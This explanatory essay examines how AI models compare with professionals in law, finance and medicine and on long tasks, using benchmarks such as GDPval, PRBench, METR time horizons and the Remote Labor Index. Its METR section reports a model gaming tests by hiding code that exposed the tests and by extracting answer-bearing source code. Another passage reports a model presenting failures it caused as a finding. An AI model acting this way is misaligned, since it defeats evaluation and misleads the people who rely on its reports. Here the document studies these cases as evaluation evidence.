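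The average task time is also uncertain. The formula uses 6.7 hours, but the first version of the paper lists a mean of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks. With the longer time and the same review, the break-even rate would fall to about 20% and GPT-5's saving would rise to 1.24-fold.

A professional could also keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then (M + R)/w, or about 291 minutes for GPT-5, a 1.39-fold saving. But this assumes that every attempt at every task has the same 39% chance of success. If the model can never do a task, the professional would review failures indefinitely. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the formula could also be too pessimistic, because people improve their requests after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

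Newer models save more time under the same assumptions, but less than the announcements suggest. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as the professionals, which implies up to 37 minutes per task. With the model's win-or-tie rate of 70.9%, the formula gives a total of about 263 minutes, a 1.5-fold speedup. If review still took 109 minutes, the speedup could not exceed 3.7-fold, even with a model that answered instantly and never failed. Firms could exceed that limit only by reviewing less, for example by checking a sample of the work. How much less they can safely review depends on how serious the failures are.

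### Bad failures

The researchers asked a second group of experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's version. In just under half of the ratings, the expert found the work acceptable but weaker than the human version. In 23%, the expert thought the model's work was better, about what one would expect from judges who often disagree. In about 29%, the expert called the work bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all ratings were catastrophic, a category for work that would do serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

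GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic work would make up just under 2% of all its attempts, or roughly one in 55. The formula leaves out the cost of these failures, but we can estimate how high it would have to be to cancel the savings from using the model. GPT-5 reduced the expected cost of a task from $361 to about $307, a saving of $54. If reviewers missed every catastrophic failure, an average loss of about $3,000 per failure would cancel that saving. If they caught nine out of ten, each missed failure would have to cost about $30,000 on average. A company that pays tax in several countries could lose that much from one bad memo, but a golf club could not lose that much from a faulty booking guide. The model might therefore be worth using for the concierge's work but not the accountant's, even if it had the same success rate in both jobs.

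### Exams and practice in law and finance

Models have largely mastered the exams that lead into these professions. By April 2026 a language model had achieved a perfect score on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The LSAT tests reading and reasoning in people who have not yet studied law, so a perfect score is little evidence of legal knowledge. The exams for Chartered Financial Analysts (CFA) are closer to the job, and candidates usually need years to pass all three levels. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested models on 980 questions from mock exams. Six models passed every level, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first level.

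Scores are lower when the questions come from practice. For Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* (PRBench), 182 lawyers and finance professionals contributed 1,100 questions of the kind that arise in their work. About 30% are conversations in which the circumstances emerge gradually, as they would with a client. GPT-5 scored 94.3% on the second level of the mock CFA exams, but 51.3% on PRBench's finance questions and 39% on the harder half of them. On the harder half of the legal questions, the best model scored 37%. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led in finance with 53.3%.

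The exam and PRBench percentages are not directly comparable. Someone who scores 94% on the CFA exam has answered almost every question correctly, whereas 51% on PRBench means the answers earned about half of the available rubric credit. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to +10, with negative weights penalising harmful or wrong advice. For example, a tax memo that could earn 30 points might earn 24 for identifying the right relief and explaining the conditions, but lose 10 for telling the client to ignore a filing deadline. It would score 14/30, or 47%, although it covered 80% of what the client needed. Without a professional's score under the same rubrics, we cannot tell how far 51% is from an expert's work.

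On PRBench, the models often reached the right conclusion without adequately explaining how, and they handled uncertainty poorly. These weaknesses matter more in practice than in an exam, because a partner who signs a memo needs to follow the argument and see which parts are doubtful.

An OpenAI model, o4-mini, grades the answers. Its grades match those of human experts about 80% of the time, as often as the experts' grades match one another. Models tend to favour their own output, as Patwardhan and colleagues note about their own grader. When Scale AI published its results, OpenAI's models held the top three places in both fields on the harder questions. Claude Opus 4.6 later took the lead, which suggests that any favouritism does not determine which model ranks first. Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, so it benefits when a benchmark exposes weaknesses that more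 data might fix.

Scores also vary widely between tests within finance. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports 88.5% on its internal investment-banking tasks, in which the model builds financial spreadsheets, but 60.0% on a test called FinanceAgent. The same model scored 54.1% on OfficeQA Pro, another test of knowledge work. Outsiders cannot inspect the internal tasks, which may simply be easier. OpenAI's developers may also have concentrated on problems they could measure every day.

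Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers, publishes the APEX benchmarks. APEX-Agents, the most demanding of these for law and finance, has tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours. The model has to find what it needs in a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and other applications. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 73.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. On the separate accounting benchmark, Opus 5.5 leads with 61.8% and GPT-6 Astra has 57.9%.

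Like Scale AI, Mercor has a commercial interest in showing developers what their models cannot do. Its own experts wrote the tasks. A developer could hire similar experts to write training material, which could raise a model's score faster than its ability to do other kinds of legal or financial work.

Another of Mercor's results illustrates how much a familiar test can overstate a model's ability. BrowseComp is a public set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. It tests the kind of research that junior staff do in many offices. Mercor extended it with new questions. GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4% on the original and 63.2% on the extended version, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% and 73.0%. The new questions may be harder, which would lower both models' scores, but greater difficulty would not so easily explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtook GPT-6 Sol.

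Scores on AutomationBench, which OpenAI listed under tool use in July 2026 and under professional work in September, are lower still. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%, and two months later OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, compared with 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's score is more than double Sol's, a much larger relative gain than on most tests of office work. OpenAI's tables include no score for office workers on the same tasks.

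### When every requirement counts

A rubric can give credit for each criterion that an answer meets, or it can pass only answers that meet all of them. The choice can change a score dramatically. PRBench has a median of 17 criteria for a legal question. Suppose a model meets each of 17 criteria 95% of the time, and that its failures are independent of one another. With partial credit, it scores 95%. If it has to meet every criterion, it passes only

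0.95^17 ≈ 42%

of the time. At 90% per criterion the pass rate drops to 17%, and at 99% it is 84%. A small improvement in care can thus produce a large jump in an all-or-nothing score, and a low score does not necessarily mean that most of the work is wrong.

In reality, failures are not independent. A model that misunderstands a contract may fail ten criteria in the same memo and none in the next. If a model averaged 95% by writing perfect memos and a few worthless ones, 95% of its memos would pass every criterion. If a model with the same average never missed more than one criterion per memo, only 15% would. A client would rather have the first model if worthless memos are easy to spot, while a reviewer with time to correct one small mistake per memo might prefer the second. They could not tell which model they had from the average or the pass rate alone.

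Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers, uses a stricter rule than partial credit in its benchmark, LAB-AA v1.1. The model receives a detailed brief, has to find the relevant facts across several documents and must meet every requirement in the finished work. According to IBTimes UK, a material factual error, such as an invented citation, results in a score of zero on the main measure. This is closer than partial credit to how a court would react if one of the ten cases a lawyer cited did not exist.

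OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed Harvey's test more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost, and that a version configured for lawyers did better still. This ratio omits the most important number, the share of tasks that Astra passed. Pass rates of 10% and 4% would support the claim, as would 80% and 35%, but a law firm could rely on the model for most of its work only in the second case. Harvey is also not impartial. Its head of applied research endorsed Astra in OpenAI's September launch announcement, saying that it approached legal work like an astute lawyer.

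The same arithmetic applies when a model must answer the same question correctly several times. On AA-AnalystAgent, in which models find and calculate figures from real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, this would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt.

The lowest scores come from GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model completes 12% of the tasks, which come from 11 fields including law and finance. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), an article from a Turkish technology site, says the best model was Claude Opus 5.5 and that every model scored zero in law. In finance, only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero.

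In one of the finance tasks, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files within a default limit of eight hours. A GDPval task would have included only the few relevant files, with instructions for using them. The difference between 84.9% on GDPval and zero on a task like this doesn't show exactly how much that help matters, because the models, tasks and scoring all differ. But GPT-5's trouble with shorter requests would lead us to expect a difference in this direction.

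Zeros for nearly every model are also hard to learn from, because a valuation with one wrong cell scores the same as a useless one, and a faulty requirement that nobody could meet would produce the same result. Testing whether experienced lawyers can complete the legal tasks in eight hours would settle whether the zeros come from weak models or a flawed benchmark. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, and a benchmark that every leading model fails is good advertising for that data. The start-ups' incentive is roughly the opposite of OpenAI's, which gains when its models appear ready for professional work.

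### Law students with o1-preview

These benchmarks all measure a model working alone, although most professionals would use one as an assistant. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence of a model's value in that role. In this randomised trial, law students completed six legal tasks with o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Vincent AI looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them, while o1-preview relied mainly on what it had learned in training.

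Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the quality of the students' work, which earlier research had not found for GPT-4. They also raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent AI. At the same quality, a 34% gain would mean finishing a task in about three quarters of the time, and a 140% gain would mean finishing it in about two fifths. The effects were largest in complex tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint.

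These gains are larger than the 1.12-fold saving that the GDPval formula gives for GPT-5, a more capable model. One likely reason is that the formula assumes the professional either accepts the model's work or starts again, whereas a student can keep a good argument from a weak draft and rewrite the rest. The students were also less experienced than GDPval's professionals, so they may have written more slowly without a model and gained more from its suggestions. The trial therefore does not show how much time a partner with 14 years' experience would save.

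The two tools differed most in their errors. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis, but their work also contained some invented material, such as non-existent sources. Those who used Vincent AI made about as many errors of this kind as students without AI. Looking up sources seems to address this problem, which longer reasoning did not. The problem matters greatly under a rule like Harvey's, where a single invented citation can cancel the benefit of a better argument.

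## Medicine

Doctors often find out eventually what was wrong with a patient, so researchers can check whether a diagnosis was correct. Treatment decisions are harder to judge, because a patient may recover despite a poor choice or die despite a good one. The best-known comparisons between models and physicians therefore concern diagnosis, and in the two most prominent, reasoning models performed much better than physicians.

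### Published cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. *Science* published the study in April 2026, but it mostly tested o1-preview, a model from September 2024, so its results probably understate what current models can do.

The first experiment used 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which physicians work through a difficult real case. o1-preview read each case and wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions in order of likelihood. Its first suggestion was right in 52% of cases, and the right diagnosis was on the list in 78%. Counting suggestions that were very close or helpful raises this to 98%. Physicians had attempted 101 of the cases for an earlier study, and o1-preview did better than they had, both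 when only the first suggestion counted and when the first ten did.

The journal had published these cases, so the model might have memorized some of the answers during training. It found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the percentages imply that there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect from memorization.

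Another experiment used 20 teaching cases, each split into four stages. o1-preview earned a perfect score for its reasoning on 78 of 80 answers (98%). Attending physicians, who have finished their training, did so on 28 of 80 (35%), and residents, who are still training, on 16 of 72 (22%). However, the scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning, and a physician may keep an explanation short because colleagues will understand it. Listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the conditions most dangerous to overlook, matters more to patients than a well-written explanation, and o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians at this on the same cases.

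o1-preview's median score was 89% on five cases about what to do next for a patient, compared with 34% for physicians who could use their usual resources, such as internet searches. Five cases cover very little of medicine, though. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, the median was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The physicians' scores in these experiments came from earlier studies, so no blinded grader scored their answers alongside the model's. The emergency-room experiment was better designed in this respect.

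### Emergency records

This experiment used the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers chose them at random from patients who arrived during a two-week period and were admitted to a general ward or intensive care. They divided each record into what was known at three points: at triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; after the emergency physician's examination; and on admission to the hospital. The group's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method in more detail, but its figures differ slightly because they cover 79 patients.

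Two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same text as the models and listed up to five diagnoses at each stage. The model was the full version of o1, not o1-preview, as Fortune (2026) reported. Software then expanded abbreviations and put all the lists into the same format to hide their source. Two other attending physicians, who also co-wrote the study, had worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, and they scored the lists against it. They usually could not tell whether a list came from a person or a model. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

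The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients, one physician for 42, and the other for 38. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission, where o1 was right for only two more patients than the better physician, who was right for seven more than the other. Two physicians are a very small sample, and neither was a specialist in emergency medicine. The experiment is good evidence that o1 could match or beat two competent internists at this task, but weak evidence about physicians in general.

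The task also differs from triage, where staff have to decide who needs help first and can often do so without knowing the diagnosis. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested that decision on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The two best of seven models chose the same urgency level as the hospital's emergency physicians in 61.7% of cases, so a hospital could not replace its triage staff with these models and expect the same decisions. The models were not necessarily wrong in the other 38.3%, because the study used the physicians' decisions as the answer key and no model could score better than they did.

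Models seem to do worse with little information, even though o1's lead over physicians was larger at triage than at admission. o1 was itself less accurate at triage, but the physicians' accuracy dropped even more. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found them weakest at differential diagnosis and stronger at final diagnosis and management.

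### Ordering tests under a budget

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to run, decisions that someone else had already made in the Boston experiment. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation built from 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, each starting with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it or orders the right test. If the original doctors never ordered that test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was unhelpful for the diagnosis.

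In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely conditions, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those conditions. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from a large American health system. When there is a budget, the panel sees the estimated cost of its tests and can drop some before ordering.

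In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked whether the patient had swallowed sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a laboratory test, at a cost of $795.

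Over all 304 cases, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850. With the panel and a budget, it was right 79.9% of the time for about $2,400. o3 alone could therefore gather the evidence it needed, but wastefully. This resembles the poor choice of buttons in the game that Guiomar and colleagues used.

The human comparison in this first version was weak. Twenty-one general physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted the 56 most recent cases and diagnosed 19.9% correctly. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, and according to Fortune (2025) they could not consult textbooks or coworkers either. The researchers said they ruled out online sources because a search could have turned up the original case and its answer, and because they wanted to measure what physicians could do without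 help from AI, which some search engines now provide automatically.

The version that *Science* published in October 2026 allowed physicians to use reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports new scores of 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for general physicians. If the two groups of physicians and their cases are comparable, the earlier restriction on reference materials had lowered physicians' scores by about 16 points. That is a large effect, but a 47-point gap remains, so the restriction cannot be the main reason physicians scored lower than MAI-DxO.

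Nori and colleagues argued in 2025 that medicine is too large for any one person to master, so a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, whereas a model combines a generalist's range with much of a specialist's depth. They left open whether the fair comparison is with one physician or with a hospital team. The 2026 study still had generalists work alone, and as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out, specialists or teams usually handle cases like these. The result therefore shows how much better the system is than the doctor a patient is likely to see first, but not whether it is better than the doctors who would eventually solve the case.

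Effort may also matter. The physicians in the 2025 version had no time limit but spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, which is not long for a problem that takes up several pages in the journal. Still, the best of them reached only 41%.

Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This holds for the journal's cases, where the ratio is 2.3, but on another 325 cases from emergency departments the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%, a ratio of 1.7. The panel also accounts for less of this accuracy than the headline suggests. According to UA.News, GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal's cases, and the panel added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case but brought no significant improvement on the emergency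 cases. It helped weaker models more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

None of the patients in the journal's cases turned out to be healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, and a system catches every case but also suspects the disease in 2% of everyone else. It would flag about 21 patients in every 1,000, and 20 of them would not have the disease. Such a system could still get a perfect score on a set of cases in which everyone is seriously ill.

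### Why rubric scores are lower

Rubrics can assess more of a physician's work than diagnosis. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, 262 physicians helped produce 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 grading criteria. The best model scored 60% when the benchmark appeared in 2025, and 32% on a harder subset. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a later test. Like the scores on PRBench, these are hard to interpret without a professional's score under the same rubrics.

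*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, July 2026), a small study, reported much less favourable results. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult scenarios. Practising clinicians wrote an ideal answer to each scenario and broke the answers down into 184 criteria. Claude did best but met only 52 of the 123 criteria for clinical reasoning, or 42%. All three models met every criterion for style. They met 32% to 42% of the criteria that the clinicians considered critical and 80% to 90% of the trivial ones, although there were only ten trivial ones.

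In one scenario, a patient's hospital notes listed a diagnosis of heart failure. A blood marker of strain on the heart had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which suggested that excess fluid was no longer the problem, but all three models kept the original diagnosis. This looks like a dangerous weakness, because a doctor reading a fluent, well-organised plan may not notice that it doesn't account for the latest result.

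The labetalol example is less convincing. Labetalol lowers blood pressure and is a standard treatment for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but it can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. All three models ruled the drug out for a patient with both conditions, whereas the rubric required them to weigh its benefits against the severity of the asthma. To support this requirement, Ismail and colleagues cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received intravenous labetalol during their hospital stay for delivery, but that means more than four in five did not. This scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met.

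A model can win a diagnosis contest and fail such a rubric partly because the contest tests much less. In the Boston experiment, a list of five conditions earned full credit if one was right, with no penalty for the other four. With a 30-criterion rubric, the model also loses points for what it leaves out, such as a drug interaction or the decision not to resuscitate a patient whose heart stops during a transfer, neither of which follows from the diagnosis alone.

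The choice of cases also affects the scores. The journal picks cases that are hard for physicians, often because the disease is rare, and a model trained on text about rare diseases has an advantage on such cases. Ismail and colleagues kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60% on it, which guaranteed low scores, as the selection of questions did for Humanity's Last Exam.

They did not give the scenarios to any physicians, either. Physicians had a median score of 34% on Brodeur and colleagues' management cases, which were also graded with a rubric. A score of 42% on a demanding rubric could therefore be better or worse than a typical doctor's. The study helps show which mistakes models make, but not how models compare with physicians.

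### Physicians and patients using a model

A model that does well alone may still help its user very little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit from using GPT-4 but not a modest one.

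Physicians with GPT-4 had access to a tool that outscored them by 16 points, but they gained little of that advantage. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not test these explanations. If physicians reject a model's correct answers because the answers surprise them, a more accurate model will not help much. A hospital might gain more by having physicians write down their own diagnosis first and then explain any disagreement with the model.

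For treatment decisions, by contrast, physicians using GPT-4 did about as well as the model alone. On the five management cases, which come from another study by Goh and colleagues, the median score was 41% for physicians with GPT-4, 34% for physicians without it, and 42% for GPT-4 alone. Both studies used GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model. o1-preview later scored 89% on the same cases, but Brodeur and colleagues tested it only on its own, so their study does not show how well physicians would do with it.

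Patients have a harder task than physicians. In a study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, members of the public did much worse with a model than the model did alone. A written case contains the relevant facts, selected by someone who knows which ones matter, but a person with chest pain may not think to mention a long flight the week before. If the model offers three explanations, the person also has to judge which one fits. A developer that tests its model only on written cases will therefore overestimate how much it helps people who ask about their own symptoms.

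### What the records leave out

Adam Rodman, a senior author on the Boston study, told reporters that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world", according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model did work on real records, with their gaps and clutter. But the study describes the emergency experiment as a proof of concept and notes that it tested humans and machines on text alone. Clinicians also hear how distressed a patient sounds and look at scans themselves, and Brodeur and colleagues cite research suggesting that models are weaker with such information.

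The nurses and doctors whom a model might be expected to replace also wrote part of the text. At triage, o1 read a nurse's notes, which included a presumptive diagnosis, and by admission it could read the treating doctors' assessment and plan. The two physicians in the comparison had the same notes, so the comparison was fair, but the scores measure second opinions on patients whom someone else had already examined. They do not measure how well o1 would do if it had to examine the patient itself, or if the nurse had left out an important detail.

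None of these studies measured whether patients recovered faster or died less often. A better diagnosis may not change the outcome if the treatment would have been the same, though a wrong one can lead to a harmful procedure. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in actual care. According to UA.News, Microsoft plans to test its system at Beth Israel Deaconess with patients who agree to use it alongside their normal treatment, and to compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions. This would show how the system performs with real patients instead of a gatekeeper. To find out whether it improves patients' health, researchers would also have to let some doctors act on its advice and track their patients' outcomes.

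## Reliability and long tasks

Most of the comparisons so far are of single pieces of work, such as a diagnosis, a memo or a proof. A model whose individual answers are as good as an expert's can still fail at a long task if its errors accumulate and it doesn't detect them.

### How errors add up

If each of a project's n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole project succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, about 37% of 100-step projects succeed. At 99.9%, about 90% do. This improvement would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point, but it more than doubles the share of 100-step projects completed without a mistake.

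The formula assumes that mistakes are permanent and that steps don't affect one another, but neither is true of most work. If an accountant makes an error in 1% of steps but later fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and about 90% of 100-step projects succeed. This accountant does as well as one who makes a tenth as many errors but never checks for them. An error can also cause others. For example, someone who misreads a ledger in the first week will use the wrong figure in later calculations. Long projects can therefore go much better or much worse than the formula predicts.

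Models have become better at recovering from errors. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, models can complete longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. But recovery requires noticing that something is wrong. GPT-6 Astra failed to do so in a test of models on Epoch AI's own work, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). It ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

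A related weakness is guessing instead of declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, measures this with a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its rate is 50%, although only 20% of all its responses are wrong.

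Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 50%, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus model, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. It also had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, so a more capable model can be more prone to guessing. When a model admits during a long project that it doesn't know something, someone knows to look up the answer, whereas a guess is recorded as fact. An agent with a search tool can look things up itself, but only if it recognises that it needs to.

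### METR's time horizon

METR measures how performance changes with the length of a task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on most of its more than one hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, this curve predicts success from the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

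P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR also notes that its professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

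In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon 3 hours 6 minutes. If we take 16 hours as the exact value, these two points determine the whole curve, with β at about 0.84, and we can read off the lengths for higher success rates:

| Success rate | Length of task in human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
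| 50% | At least 16 hours | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | About half an hour | Extrapolation |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | Extrapolation |

The last two rows extend an uncertain fit to where it is least reliable. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 95% value would fall to about 19 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Still, a user who can accept only one failure in 20 should probably keep to tasks of well under an hour.

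The two estimates also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon, or just over five hours for Mythos Preview. The reported 80% horizon is at most 19% of the 50% horizon. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than compounding alone would produce, with more failures on short tasks and fewer on very long ones.

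The likely reason is that tasks differ in much more than length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures are concentrated in certain kinds of task, a firm can learn which ones to keep for its staff, whereas it would have to check everything if they were scattered at random.

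### When tasks run out or models cheat

A set of tasks can locate the 50% point well only if it contains enough tasks on both sides of that point. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data do little to constrain the fitted curve, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time. Below that limit, the method has been fairly stable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

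GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

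| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

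The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant of these for a user who wants the work done, because a program that passes by copying the answer is useless. But the figure may understate what Sol could do. Like the agents that took shortcuts on differential equations, Sol might have solved some of these tasks properly if it had been forced to.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment METR published on 20 November, also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

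The new assessment also included work that no program can mark, and the models did badly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer time horizons on checkable tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well models do work that depends on judgement.

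In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons badly overstate what models can do in real workplaces, because tasks that a computer can grade are tidier than ordinary work. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that the length of the internal research tasks OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR partly agrees, having found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. But workplace data are also biased. As models improve, employees may give them harder tasks, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises.

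### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, product designs, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average project value of $633 and an average completion time of 28.9 hours, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. None of the work is marked automatically.

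Three evaluators decide by majority whether the agent's result meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on 218 of the projects.

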